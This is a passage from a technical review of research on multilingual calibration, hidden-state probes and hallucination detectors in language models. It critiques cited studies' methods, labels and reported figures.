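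A probe with equal weights on all layers did about as well as the original. Information from the middle layers carries over into the later ones, and v can extract it from the average. The ablations gave nearly the same profile for this probe, which supports the emphasis on middle layers. But the ablations changed only the probe's input, so they don't show that the models use the signal when they answer.

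### Calibration in more than 100 languages

Confidence can also be measured without training a probe, by using the probability a model already gives to the answer it chooses. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how well this probability matches accuracy outside English. They tested eight model families on multiple-choice questions from MMMLU, which covers 15 languages, and Belebele, a reading test in 122 language varieties.

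Their main measure, expected calibration error (ECE), weights the gap in each confidence band by the band's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where N is the number of answers and n_b is the number in band b. Here is an example with 100 answers.

| Answers in band | Average confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30% | 28 | 35% | 5 points |
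| 15 | 60% | 6 | 40% | 20 points |
| 5 | 90% | 2 | 40% | 50 points |

The error is 0.80 × 5 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 50 = 9.5 points. Overall confidence (37.5%) and accuracy (36%) differ by only 1.5 points because the model is underconfident in the first band and overconfident in the other two, so the errors partly cancel.

Zhou and colleagues report that LLaMA3 (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) had an ECE on MMMLU of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in the other 14 languages. Six of the other seven model families also had a lower error in English, though Qwen3's gap was only 1.6 points. The exception was Olmo3, which was badly calibrated in every language. On Belebele, LLaMA3's Brier score tended to be worse in languages with fewer web pages (Spearman ρ = −0.59). The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong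 one.

Some of the published ECE values can't come from the formula above. With that formula, ECE can't exceed the square root of the Brier score. For Mistral in Bengali, the Brier score is 0.117, so the ECE can be at most 34%, but Zhou and colleagues report 49.7%. For LLaMA3 in Chinese, they report 41.9%, but the maximum given its average confidence on right and wrong answers is about 36%. They may have averaged the bands without weighting them by size. In the example above, that would raise the ECE from 9.5 points to 25, mostly because of five answers.

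The contrast between 4.6% and 23.1% may therefore overstate the difference. AUROC, which doesn't use bands, is also higher for English, at 0.80 against an average of 0.64 in other languages.

LLaMA3's confidence averages 24% in Japanese. If the four answer letters shared all the probability, the largest share would be at least 25%, so some of the probability must be going to other tokens. LLaMA3's apparent underconfidence in such languages may partly reflect uncertainty about how to format the reply. Formatting doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because English kept its advantage when Zhou and colleagues scored the full text of each option and compared only the four options.

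A low ECE can also be uninformative. LLaMA3's lowest ECE outside English is 8.2%, for Yoruba. It answered 27.4% of the Yoruba questions correctly, little better than guessing among four options, and its confidence averaged 29.4%. The two percentages are close, but the confidence hardly separates right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.58).

### Taking confidence from earlier layers

Zhou and colleagues next looked for a better source of confidence inside the model. They used the logit lens to decode the hidden state after each layer, and measured confidence as the probability that layer gave to the final layer's answer.

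In English, calibration improved steadily up to the last layer. In most other languages, it peaked somewhat earlier and then worsened, with the best layers starting at layer 24 in LLaMA3 and layer 26 in Aya, out of 32 in each. Calibration error at layer 29 of LLaMA3 was lower than at the final layer by more than 13 points in German and more than 16 points in Hindi. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

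Zhou and colleagues suggest that the late-intermediate layers still represent meaning in a form shared across languages, while the final layers adapt it to output patterns that come mainly from English training. The models with the most English-centred training do have the largest gaps, but no experiment isolates this cause. ECE could also be better in earlier layers for a simpler reason. Confidence in the final answer starts near zero in the early layers, so in a model that ends up overconfident, it must pass through the model's actual accuracy as it rises. At that layer, average confidence is about right, so ECE can improve even if the layer contains no better information about which answers are wrong.

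AUROC helps distinguish these explanations. When Zhou and colleagues took confidence from the single layer with the lowest average ECE, LLaMA3's AUROC on MMMLU rose from 0.64 to 0.71, a real gain in information. For Aya, which was overconfident, AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.67 while ECE improved by 7 points, which fits the simpler explanation.

Their full method, the Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble (LACE), chooses layers separately for each language:

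1. Collect about 1,000 questions with known answers in the language, and record the model's final answer to each.
2. Compute every layer's confidence in those final answers, and the resulting ECE.
3. Keep all the layers whose ECE is lower than the final layer's.
4. For a new question, average the probabilities from the chosen layers and use the average for the final answer as the confidence.
5. Optionally, correct the result with a calibration curve fitted to the same language.

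The optional correction can be temperature scaling or isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as confidence rises. The table shows ECE before and after correction.

| Model and test | Final layer | LACE | LACE with isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, MMMLU | 22.4% | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| Aya, MMMLU | 24.4% | 11.4% | 3.5% |
| LLaMA3, Belebele | 17.7% | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| Aya, Belebele | 15.7% | 10.2% | 4.8% |
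| Llama-3.1-70B, MMMLU | 23.5% | 6.1% | 2.8% |

The last column combines the effects of two changes, because LACE uses earlier layers and also fits a separate curve for each language. The isotonic regression that Zhou and colleagues applied to the final layer used one curve for all languages and left LLaMA3's error on MMMLU at 20.2%. Fitting a separate curve for each language might have lowered that error a lot, even without using earlier layers.

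Averaging the same layers in every language, with no added curve, gives better evidence for the earlier layers. It reduced LLaMA3's error on MMMLU from 22.4% to 11.8% and raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.74. For Aya, the error fell from 24.4% to 13.1%, but AUROC barely changed.

The gains are smaller when the model writes its own answers. LACE lowered LLaMA3's average error from 24.4% to 20.8% on MKQA, and from 35.5% to 19.1% on school maths problems. Results for English got slightly worse on both. On the maths problems, a selector that used only the confidence at each layer, with no information about the language, did about as well as LACE.

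LACE needs labelled questions in every language, so it doesn't test zero-shot transfer. About 500 per language were enough to recover most of the same layers, while with 100 the overlap was only moderate. For Lao or Khmer, even 500 checked questions could be expensive. The French-trained probe needs no labelled questions in a new language, but its confidence scores there can be badly wrong without any warning.

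### How hard a maths problem is

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, predicted how difficult math problems are for people. They used 3,975 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, each with a difficulty score between 0 and 1 based on how often people solved it. GPT-5.1 translated the problems into 20 languages, including French, Chinese, Telugu and Swahili.

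For each language and layer, they trained a linear probe on the last token of about 3,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others. The method was ridge regression, which chooses w and b to minimise

Σ (d_i − w·x_i − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where d_i is the difficulty of problem i, x_i is its hidden state, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. They scored each probe by Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the predicted difficulties with the true order. It is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the average of the best results for each pair of languages, with the average layer where they occurred.

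| Model | Layers | Same language | Best layer | Other languages | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.822 | 30.1 | 0.783 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.805 | 22.6 | 0.771 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.797 | 12.1 | 0.761 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.849 | 14.3 | 0.783 | 8.6 |

Civelli and colleagues conclude that models first form a difficulty estimate shared across languages, then make it specific to each language. The evidence for the shared estimate is strong. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe applied to another language scores 0.177 lower on average at the layer that works best within its own language than at the best layer for that language pair.

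The evidence that later layers refine the estimate is weaker. Within one language, moving the probe from its best layer to the one that transfers best lowers its score by only 0.014. Civelli and colleagues chose the best layer and λ by performance on the test problems, so a difference this small may partly reflect that selection. In Qwen3-8B, the best layer within a language is at about 40% of the model's depth, which isn't late.

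Numbers and formulas in maths problems also look the same in Swahili and English. A probe could learn to associate long expressions or certain symbols with hard problems. It would then transfer well from quite early layers even if the model did not estimate its own chances of success. A text-only baseline of the kind Garg proposed would show how well such cues alone predict difficulty.

Civelli and colleagues describe difficulty as the model's own estimate, but the labels are scores that record how well human contestants did, and they don't change with the model or the language. A problem that few people solved may be easy for a model that has seen many like it. A model can also be unable to answer a short question about an obscure person, even if the question isn't difficult in the sense of these scores. A difficulty probe therefore provides little direct evidence about gaps in a model's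 knowledge. It is useful here mainly because it suggests another explanation for why other probes transfer. If languages share a direction for difficulty, a probe for wrong answers could transfer between them by following that direction.

### Whether the layer findings conflict

Civelli and colleagues say that "shallow" layers transfer best, whereas premise probes transferred worst near the bottom of the model. These findings differ less than the wording suggests.

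| Study | What the labels record | Model | Best layers across languages | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | True or false premise | Qwen2.5-7B | 19 of 28 | Accuracy |
| Civelli and colleagues | Human success rate | Llama-3.1-8B | About 16 of 32 | Rank correlation |
| Civelli and colleagues | Human success rate | Qwen3-8B | About 9 of 36 | Rank correlation |
| Kyriakou and colleagues | Model's own answers | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B | Middle layers | AUROC |
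| Zhou and colleagues | Model's own answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 24 and above, of 32 | Calibration error |

In Llama-3.1-8B, difficulty probes transfer best halfway through the layers, which is shallow only compared with layer 30. Premise probes also transferred best in the model's middle layers, and both studies found that transfer gets worse again towards the final layers.

The Qwen models do differ, with the best layer at 24% of the depth for difficulty and 68% for premises. Some of this gap may come from the measures, because a fixed offset between languages can ruin a probe's accuracy but doesn't affect rank correlation. Such offsets caused much of the premise probes' loss of accuracy in the early layers. The tasks also differ, since a model has to recall a fact before its state can reflect a false premise, while the wording of a maths problem already gives clues to its difficulty. The models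 are also from different generations. Training both kinds of probe on the same Qwen model and scoring both by rank would show how much of the gap remains.

Zhou and colleagues' recommendation to use late layers is not a contradiction either. They measured confidence through the model's decoding step, which works properly only on states that already resemble the final ones. A probe learns its own weights, so it can read a signal long before the model could decode it into an answer.

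### Translated questions and local facts

Nearly all of the questions in these studies were first written in English, so they mostly cover facts that are well documented in English. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) separated the effect of language from the effect of local knowledge. Kale asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to answer each question correctly, both before and after answering. He used questions in English, the same questions in Marathi, and 201 new questions that native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports. Calibration was largely the same after translation but much worse on the local questions.

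Kale measured stated confidence and did not read the models' hidden states. The local questions also differ from the translated ones in subject, so Marathi itself may not be the cause. Even so, the result suggests that tests built from translations can make confidence look more reliable than it would be for people asking about their own region. The models' estimates before answering were also poor in English. On trivia questions, their AUROC was 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Claude. Kyriakou and colleagues' probes averaged 0.68 in unseen languages, using only the question. The two sets of figures come from different questions and very different models, so they don't show which method is better. Kale also found that when a model made up an answer, its confidence stayed high afterwards.

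## Detecting hallucinated answers in Arabic, Bangla, Amharic and Hinglish

A probe on the last token of a question predicts whether the model will answer correctly, while a hallucination detector judges the answer after the model has written it. The detector can therefore also use the words of the answer, the probability of each word, and the way the hidden states changed as the model wrote. If a model answers the same question twice and is right only once, the probe must give both attempts the same score, but the detector can give them different scores. The drawback is that the model has already written the false answer, so an application can only withhold it or attach a warning.

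*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) compared linear probes on the last token before the answer with probes on the last token of the answer, in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In English, the probes before the answer had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.77, and those at the end of it had 0.81 to 0.89. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so each question had only one possible answer. The gain therefore can't come from seeing which of several possible answers the model gave. More likely, the finished answer puts the same information in a form that a linear probe can extract more easily.

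The two tasks also treat refusals differently. If a model can't answer a question about an obscure fact and replies "I don't know", the question lies outside its knowledge boundary, but the reply isn't a hallucination. An answer detector can therefore score well partly by recognising such phrases.

It also matters who wrote the answers. Some tests use the model's own answers, while others record its hidden states as it reads right and wrong answers from elsewhere. Those states may differ when the model reads someone else's mistake rather than making its own.

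### CrossHallu: from English to Arabic and back

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) trained detectors on models' own answers in English or Arabic and tested them in the other language. Of the six models used, ALLaM-7B and SILMA-9B specialise in Arabic, while Phi-4-mini, Ministral-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Aya-23-8B cover many languages.

The questions came from two datasets, TruthfulQA and HalluScore. TruthfulQA has 817 English questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions. GPT-4o translated them into Arabic, and the team corrected the translations and dropped the questions that had lost their meaning, which left 772. HalluScore has 827 questions written independently in Arabic, including some on Arab culture, religion and mathematical reasoning. The test sets are small, with 193 questions from TruthfulQA and 206 from HalluScore.

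GPT-4o also labelled every answer by comparing it with a reference. Paraphrases of the reference counted as correct. An answer with one clear factual error counted as a hallucination even if the rest was right, but expressions of uncertainty never counted as hallucinations. One annotator, fluent in English and Arabic, checked 180 answers without seeing GPT-4o's labels and agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1% of them. Unlike Xiao and colleagues' premise labels, these labels can differ between the English and Arabic versions of a question.

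### What the detector measures

The detector uses about 70 numbers that summarise how the model behaved while writing, rather than using the hidden states directly. Alansari and colleagues took this design from HalluShift, an earlier English detector. The numbers come from three sources.

- Change between layers. The program takes the hidden states from every second layer and turns each one into a probability distribution, a list of positive numbers that sum to 1. It then compares each distribution with the next in two ways. Cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The Wasserstein distance is the least movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other. It averages both measures over all the tokens of the answer. A model with 32 layers has 16 selected layers and 15 neighbouring pairs, so this step gives 30 numbers.
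- Attention. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The program makes the same comparisons between the weights in neighbouring selected layers, which gives another 30 numbers.
- Token probabilities. Further numbers summarise how sure the model was of each next token. One is the top probability at its least certain step, and another counts the steps at which even the most likely token had a probability below 10%.

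A small neural network with two hidden layers turns these numbers into a hallucination score.

A linear probe works in a second language only if the label has a similar direction there. CrossHallu's detector instead uses summary numbers that mainly record how much the states change between layers, not which dimensions change. For example, reordering the dimensions of both states in the same way leaves their cosine similarity unchanged. The detector could therefore transfer between English and Arabic even if the two languages represented falsehood along unrelated directions. Successful transfer would show that hallucination disturbs the model's processing in a similar way in both languages, which is a weaker claim than saying they share a direction for falsehood. Some of the numbers also depend on answer length. A longer answer is more likely to contain an uncertain token and more likely to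 contain an error, so length alone could provide part of the signal.

### Normalising each language separately

The summary numbers have different ranges in English and Arabic. The models' token probabilities were generally lower and more spread out in Arabic, which Alansari and colleagues attribute to its complex word forms. A detector trained on English might therefore treat ordinary Arabic answers as uncertain.

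To correct this, they applied a quantile transform separately to the training answers and the test answers. The transform ranks the answers in each set on one feature and replaces each value with the value at the same rank in a standard normal distribution. If the least certain token has a probability of 0.40 in the median English answer and 0.25 in the median Arabic one, both values become 0. A value higher than 84% of those in its language becomes about 1.

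The detector uses no Arabic labels, but it relies on the distribution of the Arabic test answers. Anyone deploying it would first have to collect Arabic answers, because the quantile transform ranks each feature value against values from other answers. Mean shifting also needs unlabelled target-language data, but it shifts only each feature's average, whereas the quantile transform changes the whole shape of the distribution.

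Like mean shifting, the transform can go wrong when the languages differ in their share of hallucinations. For example, a feature might separate hallucinations from correct answers perfectly, with hallucinations at the low end. If 65% of English answers are hallucinations, the detector learns a threshold at the 65th percentile. If 77% of Arabic answers are hallucinations, the threshold for Arabic should be at the 77th percentile, so the detector wrongly labels 12% of all Arabic answers as correct, even though its AUROC is still perfect. Phi-4-mini's results imply almost exactly these shares.

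For tests within one language, Alansari and colleagues used ordinary standardisation, fitted on the training answers. The gap between same-language and cross-language results therefore reflects a change in normalisation as well as language.

### Results in each direction

The table gives the AUROC for each training set and test set, averaged over six training runs. "Arabic" stands for the Arabic version of TruthfulQA. HalluScore is also in Arabic.

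| Trained on → tested on | ALLaM | SILMA | Phi-4-mini | Ministral | Qwen2.5 | Aya | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → English | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Arabic → Arabic | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| HalluScore → HalluScore | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| English → Arabic | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
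| Arabic → English | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Arabic → HalluScore | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| HalluScore → Arabic | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| English → HalluScore | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| HalluScore → English | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Detectors trained on English and tested on Arabic score an average of 0.12 lower than detectors trained on Arabic. In the other direction, the average drop is 0.13. The drop varies widely between models. It is almost zero in both directions for Phi-4-mini. For Aya, it is only 0.03 when testing on Arabic but 0.26 when testing on English, while for Ministral it is larger when testing on Arabic. English is therefore not consistently the better language to train on.

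Changing the dataset within Arabic lowers AUROC less. Detectors trained on HalluScore lose 0.07 on the Arabic version of TruthfulQA, while detectors trained on that version gain 0.02 on average on HalluScore. This is somewhat surprising, because truth probes can fail even between two English datasets. Changing both language and dataset was no harder than changing language alone, although Alansari and colleagues call the combined change the most challenging setting. Detectors trained in English averaged 0.65 on HalluScore and 0.63 on the Arabic version of TruthfulQA, and detectors trained on either Arabic dataset had about the same AUROC in English.

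### How few correct answers HalluScore contains

The HalluScore figures depend on very few correct answers, as another of the published measures shows. The F1 score combines precision P, the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinations, with recall R, the share of hallucinations that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A detector that flags every answer has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of hallucinations in the test set. Phi-4-mini's HalluScore detector had an F1 of 97.77% in every training run. Flagging every answer would give the same score if 197 of the 206 answers were hallucinations and nine were correct, because 2 × 197 / (206 + 197) = 0.9777. The same calculation gives 12 correct answers for Aya, 16 for SILMA and 17 for Ministral.

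With nine correct answers, the standard error of the AUROC is between 0.07 and 0.09, using a standard approximation. The error margins that Alansari and colleagues report are much smaller because they cover only the variation between training runs. On TruthfulQA, where Phi-4-mini gave 45 correct answers in Arabic and 67 in English, the standard error is about 0.04.

Phi-4-mini also shows the largest gain from training on a different dataset. Its AUROC on HalluScore rises from 0.57 to 0.72 when the detector trains on the Arabic version of TruthfulQA instead of HalluScore. Alansari and colleagues suggest that HalluScore's harder and more ambiguous questions make it a noisier training set. A shortage of correct answers in HalluScore could also explain the gain. If the training questions have the same mix of correct and incorrect answers as the test questions, the detector had about 27 correct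 answers to learn from in HalluScore and about five times as many in TruthfulQA.

### When a detector ranks answers backwards

SILMA's cross-language AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.44 are below chance, so its detectors tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores. Alansari and colleagues traced this to the layer-change features by training further detectors on each group of features separately. From English to Arabic, SILMA's layer-change features alone scored 0.32, while its attention features alone scored 0.71. Attention and token probabilities together reached 0.75, close to the 0.79 of the detector trained on Arabic. Useful information carried over from English, but the layer-change features had the opposite relation to hallucination in Arabic and lowered the combined detector's AUROC.

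The paper concludes that hidden-state features are the most informative and transferable group. Its results support this within a language but not across languages. Averaged over both transfer directions and all six models, layer-change features alone score 0.56 and attention features alone score 0.61. Dropping the layer-change features from the full detector raises its average from 0.61 to 0.64, but this gain comes from SILMA. For the other five models, the full detector is slightly better.

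No one could have predicted SILMA's reversal from its English results, where its detector looked as good as ALLaM's or Qwen2.5's. A few dozen labelled Arabic answers would have revealed it.

### MultiHaluDet in French, Bangla and Amharic

Arabic has much more training text than Amharic. Singh cites MultiHaluDet, another 2026 detector, as evidence that detecting hallucinations from hidden states generalises from English to French, Bangla and Amharic.

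MultiHaluDet leaves the language model unchanged and takes hidden states from 32 points spread over its layers, which a neural network compresses into a single vector. Six standard classifiers, such as random forests and logistic regression, then score that vector, and a final logistic regression combines the six scores. To limit overfitting, the classifiers are trained on vectors that the network computed for examples outside its training data.

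The tests used two English datasets, HaluEval and TriviaQA, which Gemini 2.5 Flash translated into the other three languages. The table compares the AUROC for hidden states from Mistral-7B with that of the best competing detector in each language.

| Language | HaluEval, MultiHaluDet | HaluEval, best competitor | TriviaQA, MultiHaluDet | TriviaQA, best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.984 | 0.954 | 0.983 | 0.851 |
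| French | 0.962 | 0.921 | 0.955 | 0.813 |
| Bangla | 0.891 | 0.784 | 0.876 | 0.692 |
| Amharic | 0.785 | 0.623 | 0.758 | 0.541 |

The published description never states the language of the training examples, so it is unclear whether these figures show transfer between languages. The phrase "without requiring language-specific fine-tuning" applies to the language model, but the detector still has to learn from labelled answers in some language. Singh takes that language to be English. However, MultiHaluDet reports that all its experiments used five-fold cross-validation, which splits a dataset into fifths and tests on each fifth after training on the other four. If the Amharic data was split this way, the detector trained on labelled Amharic answers, and 0.785 is a same-language result.

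The difference matters because *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors work well within a single language, including languages other than English, and in multilingual setups, but not across languages without labelled examples from the target language. In low-resource languages, the detectors often lost several times less accuracy than the models lost on the task itself. MultiHaluDet's results fit this pattern if it was trained separately in each language, but its AUROC of 0.962 in French would be a striking exception if it was trained only on English. Until its developers clarify how it was trained, the results do not count as evidence of transfer.

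Training on English, or on all four languages together, would also create overlap between the training and test data, because each Amharic item is a translation of an English one with the same label. A fair test has to keep every version of a test question out of the training data.

### Supplied answers and their style

MultiHaluDet takes both the right and the wrong answers from its datasets, so the detector never evaluates Mistral's own answers. In the TriviaQA test, the right answers are the dataset's reference answers, and Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, wrote the wrong ones. As with SeaRefuse, a detector could therefore tell the two groups apart by style, such as length or phrasing.

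Mistral's average token probability did not help to identify the false answers. Its AUROC was 0.44 on HaluEval and 0.49 on TriviaQA, so the false answers were at least as probable as the true ones. We would expect this if a language model wrote the false answers, because models tend to assign high probability to each other's text. A trained classifier that reads hidden states could use the same cue. A text-only baseline of the kind Garg proposed would measure how well style alone identifies the false answers, but MultiHaluDet reports none.

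Translation complicates the comparison between languages. Gemini translated both the right and wrong answers, which may have smoothed out some of the differences in style. The fall from 0.984 in English to 0.785 in Amharic could then come partly from weaker style cues. It could also come from translation errors or from Mistral's poor grasp of Amharic, which the developers give as the reason. They checked 100 items per language in each dataset and found 96% of the translations accurate. Native speakers checked the Bangla, but for French and Amharic the team translated the text back into English and compared it with the original. This method can miss awkward Amharic that a translation model can still translate correctly.

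### Hindi and English in one sentence

Many people in India write to chatbots in Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English within a sentence. For example, "Bharat ki rajdhani kya hai?" ("What is the capital of India?") might become "Bharat ki capital kya hai?" A detector for Hinglish has to work with hidden states influenced by both languages.

Singh could not access natural Hinglish questions, so he built artificial ones. He started with 2,242 Hindi questions, each with a passage that contains the answer, and used a bilingual dictionary to replace up to about 40% of the nouns, verbs and other content words with English ones. Grammatical words stayed in Hindi. Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each answered the original Hindi questions, the Hinglish versions and 1,190 English questions from the passages, giving about 17,000 answers in total.

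Since the passage contains the answer, these questions test reading more than recall. The probes are meant to detect answers that don't match the passage, which is a different failure from answering beyond the knowledge boundary.

Singh trained linear probes on Hindi or English answers and tested them on Hinglish. The table compares these probes with ones trained and tested on Hinglish. The last column shows the English probe's results on new English questions.

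| Model | Token | Hinglish probe on Hinglish | Hindi probe on Hinglish | English probe on Hinglish | English probe on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | Before answer | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1 | End of answer | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Mistral | Before answer | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Mistral | End of answer | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 | Before answer | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
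| Qwen2.5 | End of answer | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

On average, the Hindi probe scored 0.01 higher on Hinglish than the Hinglish probe, and the English probe scored 0.03 lower. Singh concludes that mixing the languages weakens the signal only slightly. He suggests that the probes respond to an answer's content more than its surface form, and that the Hindi probe transfers better than the English one because the mixed sentences keep Hindi grammar and much of the Hindi wording.

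The Hindi probe may have a simpler advantage, since every Hinglish test question is an edited version of a Hindi question in its training data. The probe had already seen the same passages, and the answers often have the same label. The Hinglish probe had a harder test because cross-validation kept its test questions out of its training data. This difference could explain why a probe from another language did better than Hinglish's own in four of the six comparisons. Excluding the Hindi originals of the test questions from training would fix the problem.

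### What the Hindi labels may be measuring

The labels are a more serious concern. Singh counted an answer as faithful if its word overlap with the reference, measured by F1, was at least 0.5. Llama's answers met this threshold on 86% of the English questions and 24% of the Hindi ones. Qwen2.5 fell from 82% to 3%, and Mistral from 61% to under 1% (17 of 2,242 answers). Singh interprets this as far more hallucination in Hindi, but the answer is in the passage. A model that understood even a little Hindi could often copy the right phrase, so rates this low cast doubt on the labels.

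The models may instead have answered in English, or in full sentences. An English answer to a Hindi question can be right and still share no words with the Hindi reference, while a number written in digits would match in either language. The answers labelled faithful would then mostly be numbers and dates, and a probe could predict the label by recognising questions that ask "how many" or "when".

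Several results fit this explanation. Before the model had answered, probes predicted the Hindi labels with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97, compared with 0.76 to 0.77 for English. For Mistral, the Hindi pre-answer probe worked best at layer 2, where the model has hardly begun to compare the question with the passage. The English probes did better on Hinglish than on English in all six cases, which is odd if they were detecting errors but less so if the Hinglish labels depend on the type of question.

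Singh acknowledges that word overlap can penalise correct answers, but expects this to affect all three conditions similarly. However, answers in the wrong language would affect only the Hindi and Hinglish scores. A Hindi speaker could find out whether this happened by checking a few hundred answers.

Llama's results are the most reliable of the three because it gave several hundred faithful answers in Hindi. But the results apply to artificial Hinglish. Singh's source questions use the Devanagari script, whereas many people type the Hindi words in Latin letters with varying spellings.

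### Comparing the three detectors

The changes in AUROC below have different reference points, so they don't rank the detectors.

| Detector | What moved between languages | Target-language data used | Change in AUROC | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossHallu, English to Arabic | Network on layer changes, attention and token probabilities | Unlabelled Arabic test answers, for normalisation | −0.12 | Detector trained on Arabic |
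| CrossHallu, Arabic to English | The same | Unlabelled English test answers, for normalisation | −0.13 | Detector trained on English |
| MultiHaluDet, Amharic | Unclear, perhaps only the method | Possibly labelled Amharic answers | −0.20 | The same method in English |
| Singh, Hindi to Hinglish | Linear probe | No Hinglish, but the Hindi originals of the test questions | +0.01 | Probe trained on Hinglish |
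| Singh, English to Hinglish | Linear probe | None | −0.03 | Probe trained on Hinglish |

CrossHallu reports the weakest transfer, but it has the soundest labels and tests models on their own answers. Its detectors lose more than the French-trained confidence probe of Kyriakou and colleagues, which lost between 0.02 and 0.09 on five other languages when applied to the end of an answer. That probe was trained on thousands of questions and used the hidden states directly, while CrossHallu's detectors had fewer than 600 TruthfulQA questions and used only summary numbers. Running both detectors on the same Arabic answers would show whether the larger loss comes from Arabic or from the choice of features.

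## Whether the signal tracks truth or recognition

A detector can separate right answers from wrong ones without measuring truth. Models make many of their factual errors about obscure people and things, so a detector that measured only whether a name was familiar to the model would do well on most tests. It would fail on false answers about familiar subjects, which readers may be more inclined to believe.

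### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of recognition inside Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ a_j d_j

Here d_j is the direction of feature j, a_j is how active the feature is, and b is a fixed vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active features, so only a few a_j are above zero for any token. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. A probe, by contrast, finds a direction for a label someone chose in advance.

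The team asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the names in between. To find the best feature for unknown names, they scored each feature by the share of unknown names that activated it minus the share of known names that did. They then chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest, which favours features that work for every type. They found the best feature for known names in the same way.

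The best features were in the middle layers. The unknown-name feature responded to "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". It also responded to "Michael Joordan", while the correct spelling activated the known-name feature.

To test whether these features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of d_j to the hidden states at the end of the name and of the user's instruction. With the unknown-name feature added, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown where it had previously declined. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so the resulting states were far from normal. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, the team changed the model's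 weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed similar but weaker effects.

The features also affect recall. Some attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend less to unknown names than to known ones, and adding the unknown-name feature to a known name also reduced their attention to that name.

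But these features respond to a name, not to a particular fact about it. A model may know a player's team and year of birth but not his birthplace, and the known-name feature would be active for questions about all three. Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that predict, before the model answers, whether it will be right. The best one, in an older Gemma chat model, had an AUROC of 0.73. It also responded to ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

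### Refusal as a default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that a circuit for declining to answer is active by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that features for recognised names suppress it. They proposed that a hallucination can occur when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the requested fact.

The Gemma experiments fit this account if the unknown-name direction is part of the default, but they fit equally well with a model that answers by default and refuses only when something signals that a name is unknown.

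*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) argues that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default. The 784 test questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the model's training data ended. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and refused 147. It refused none of the 153 questions about obscure facts, although it got 102 wrong. All its refusals were on questions about later events. Nearly all of those questions name a year, and the refusals almost always opened with a phrase about the model's knowledge cutoff. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend more on a recent date in the question than on missing knowledge.

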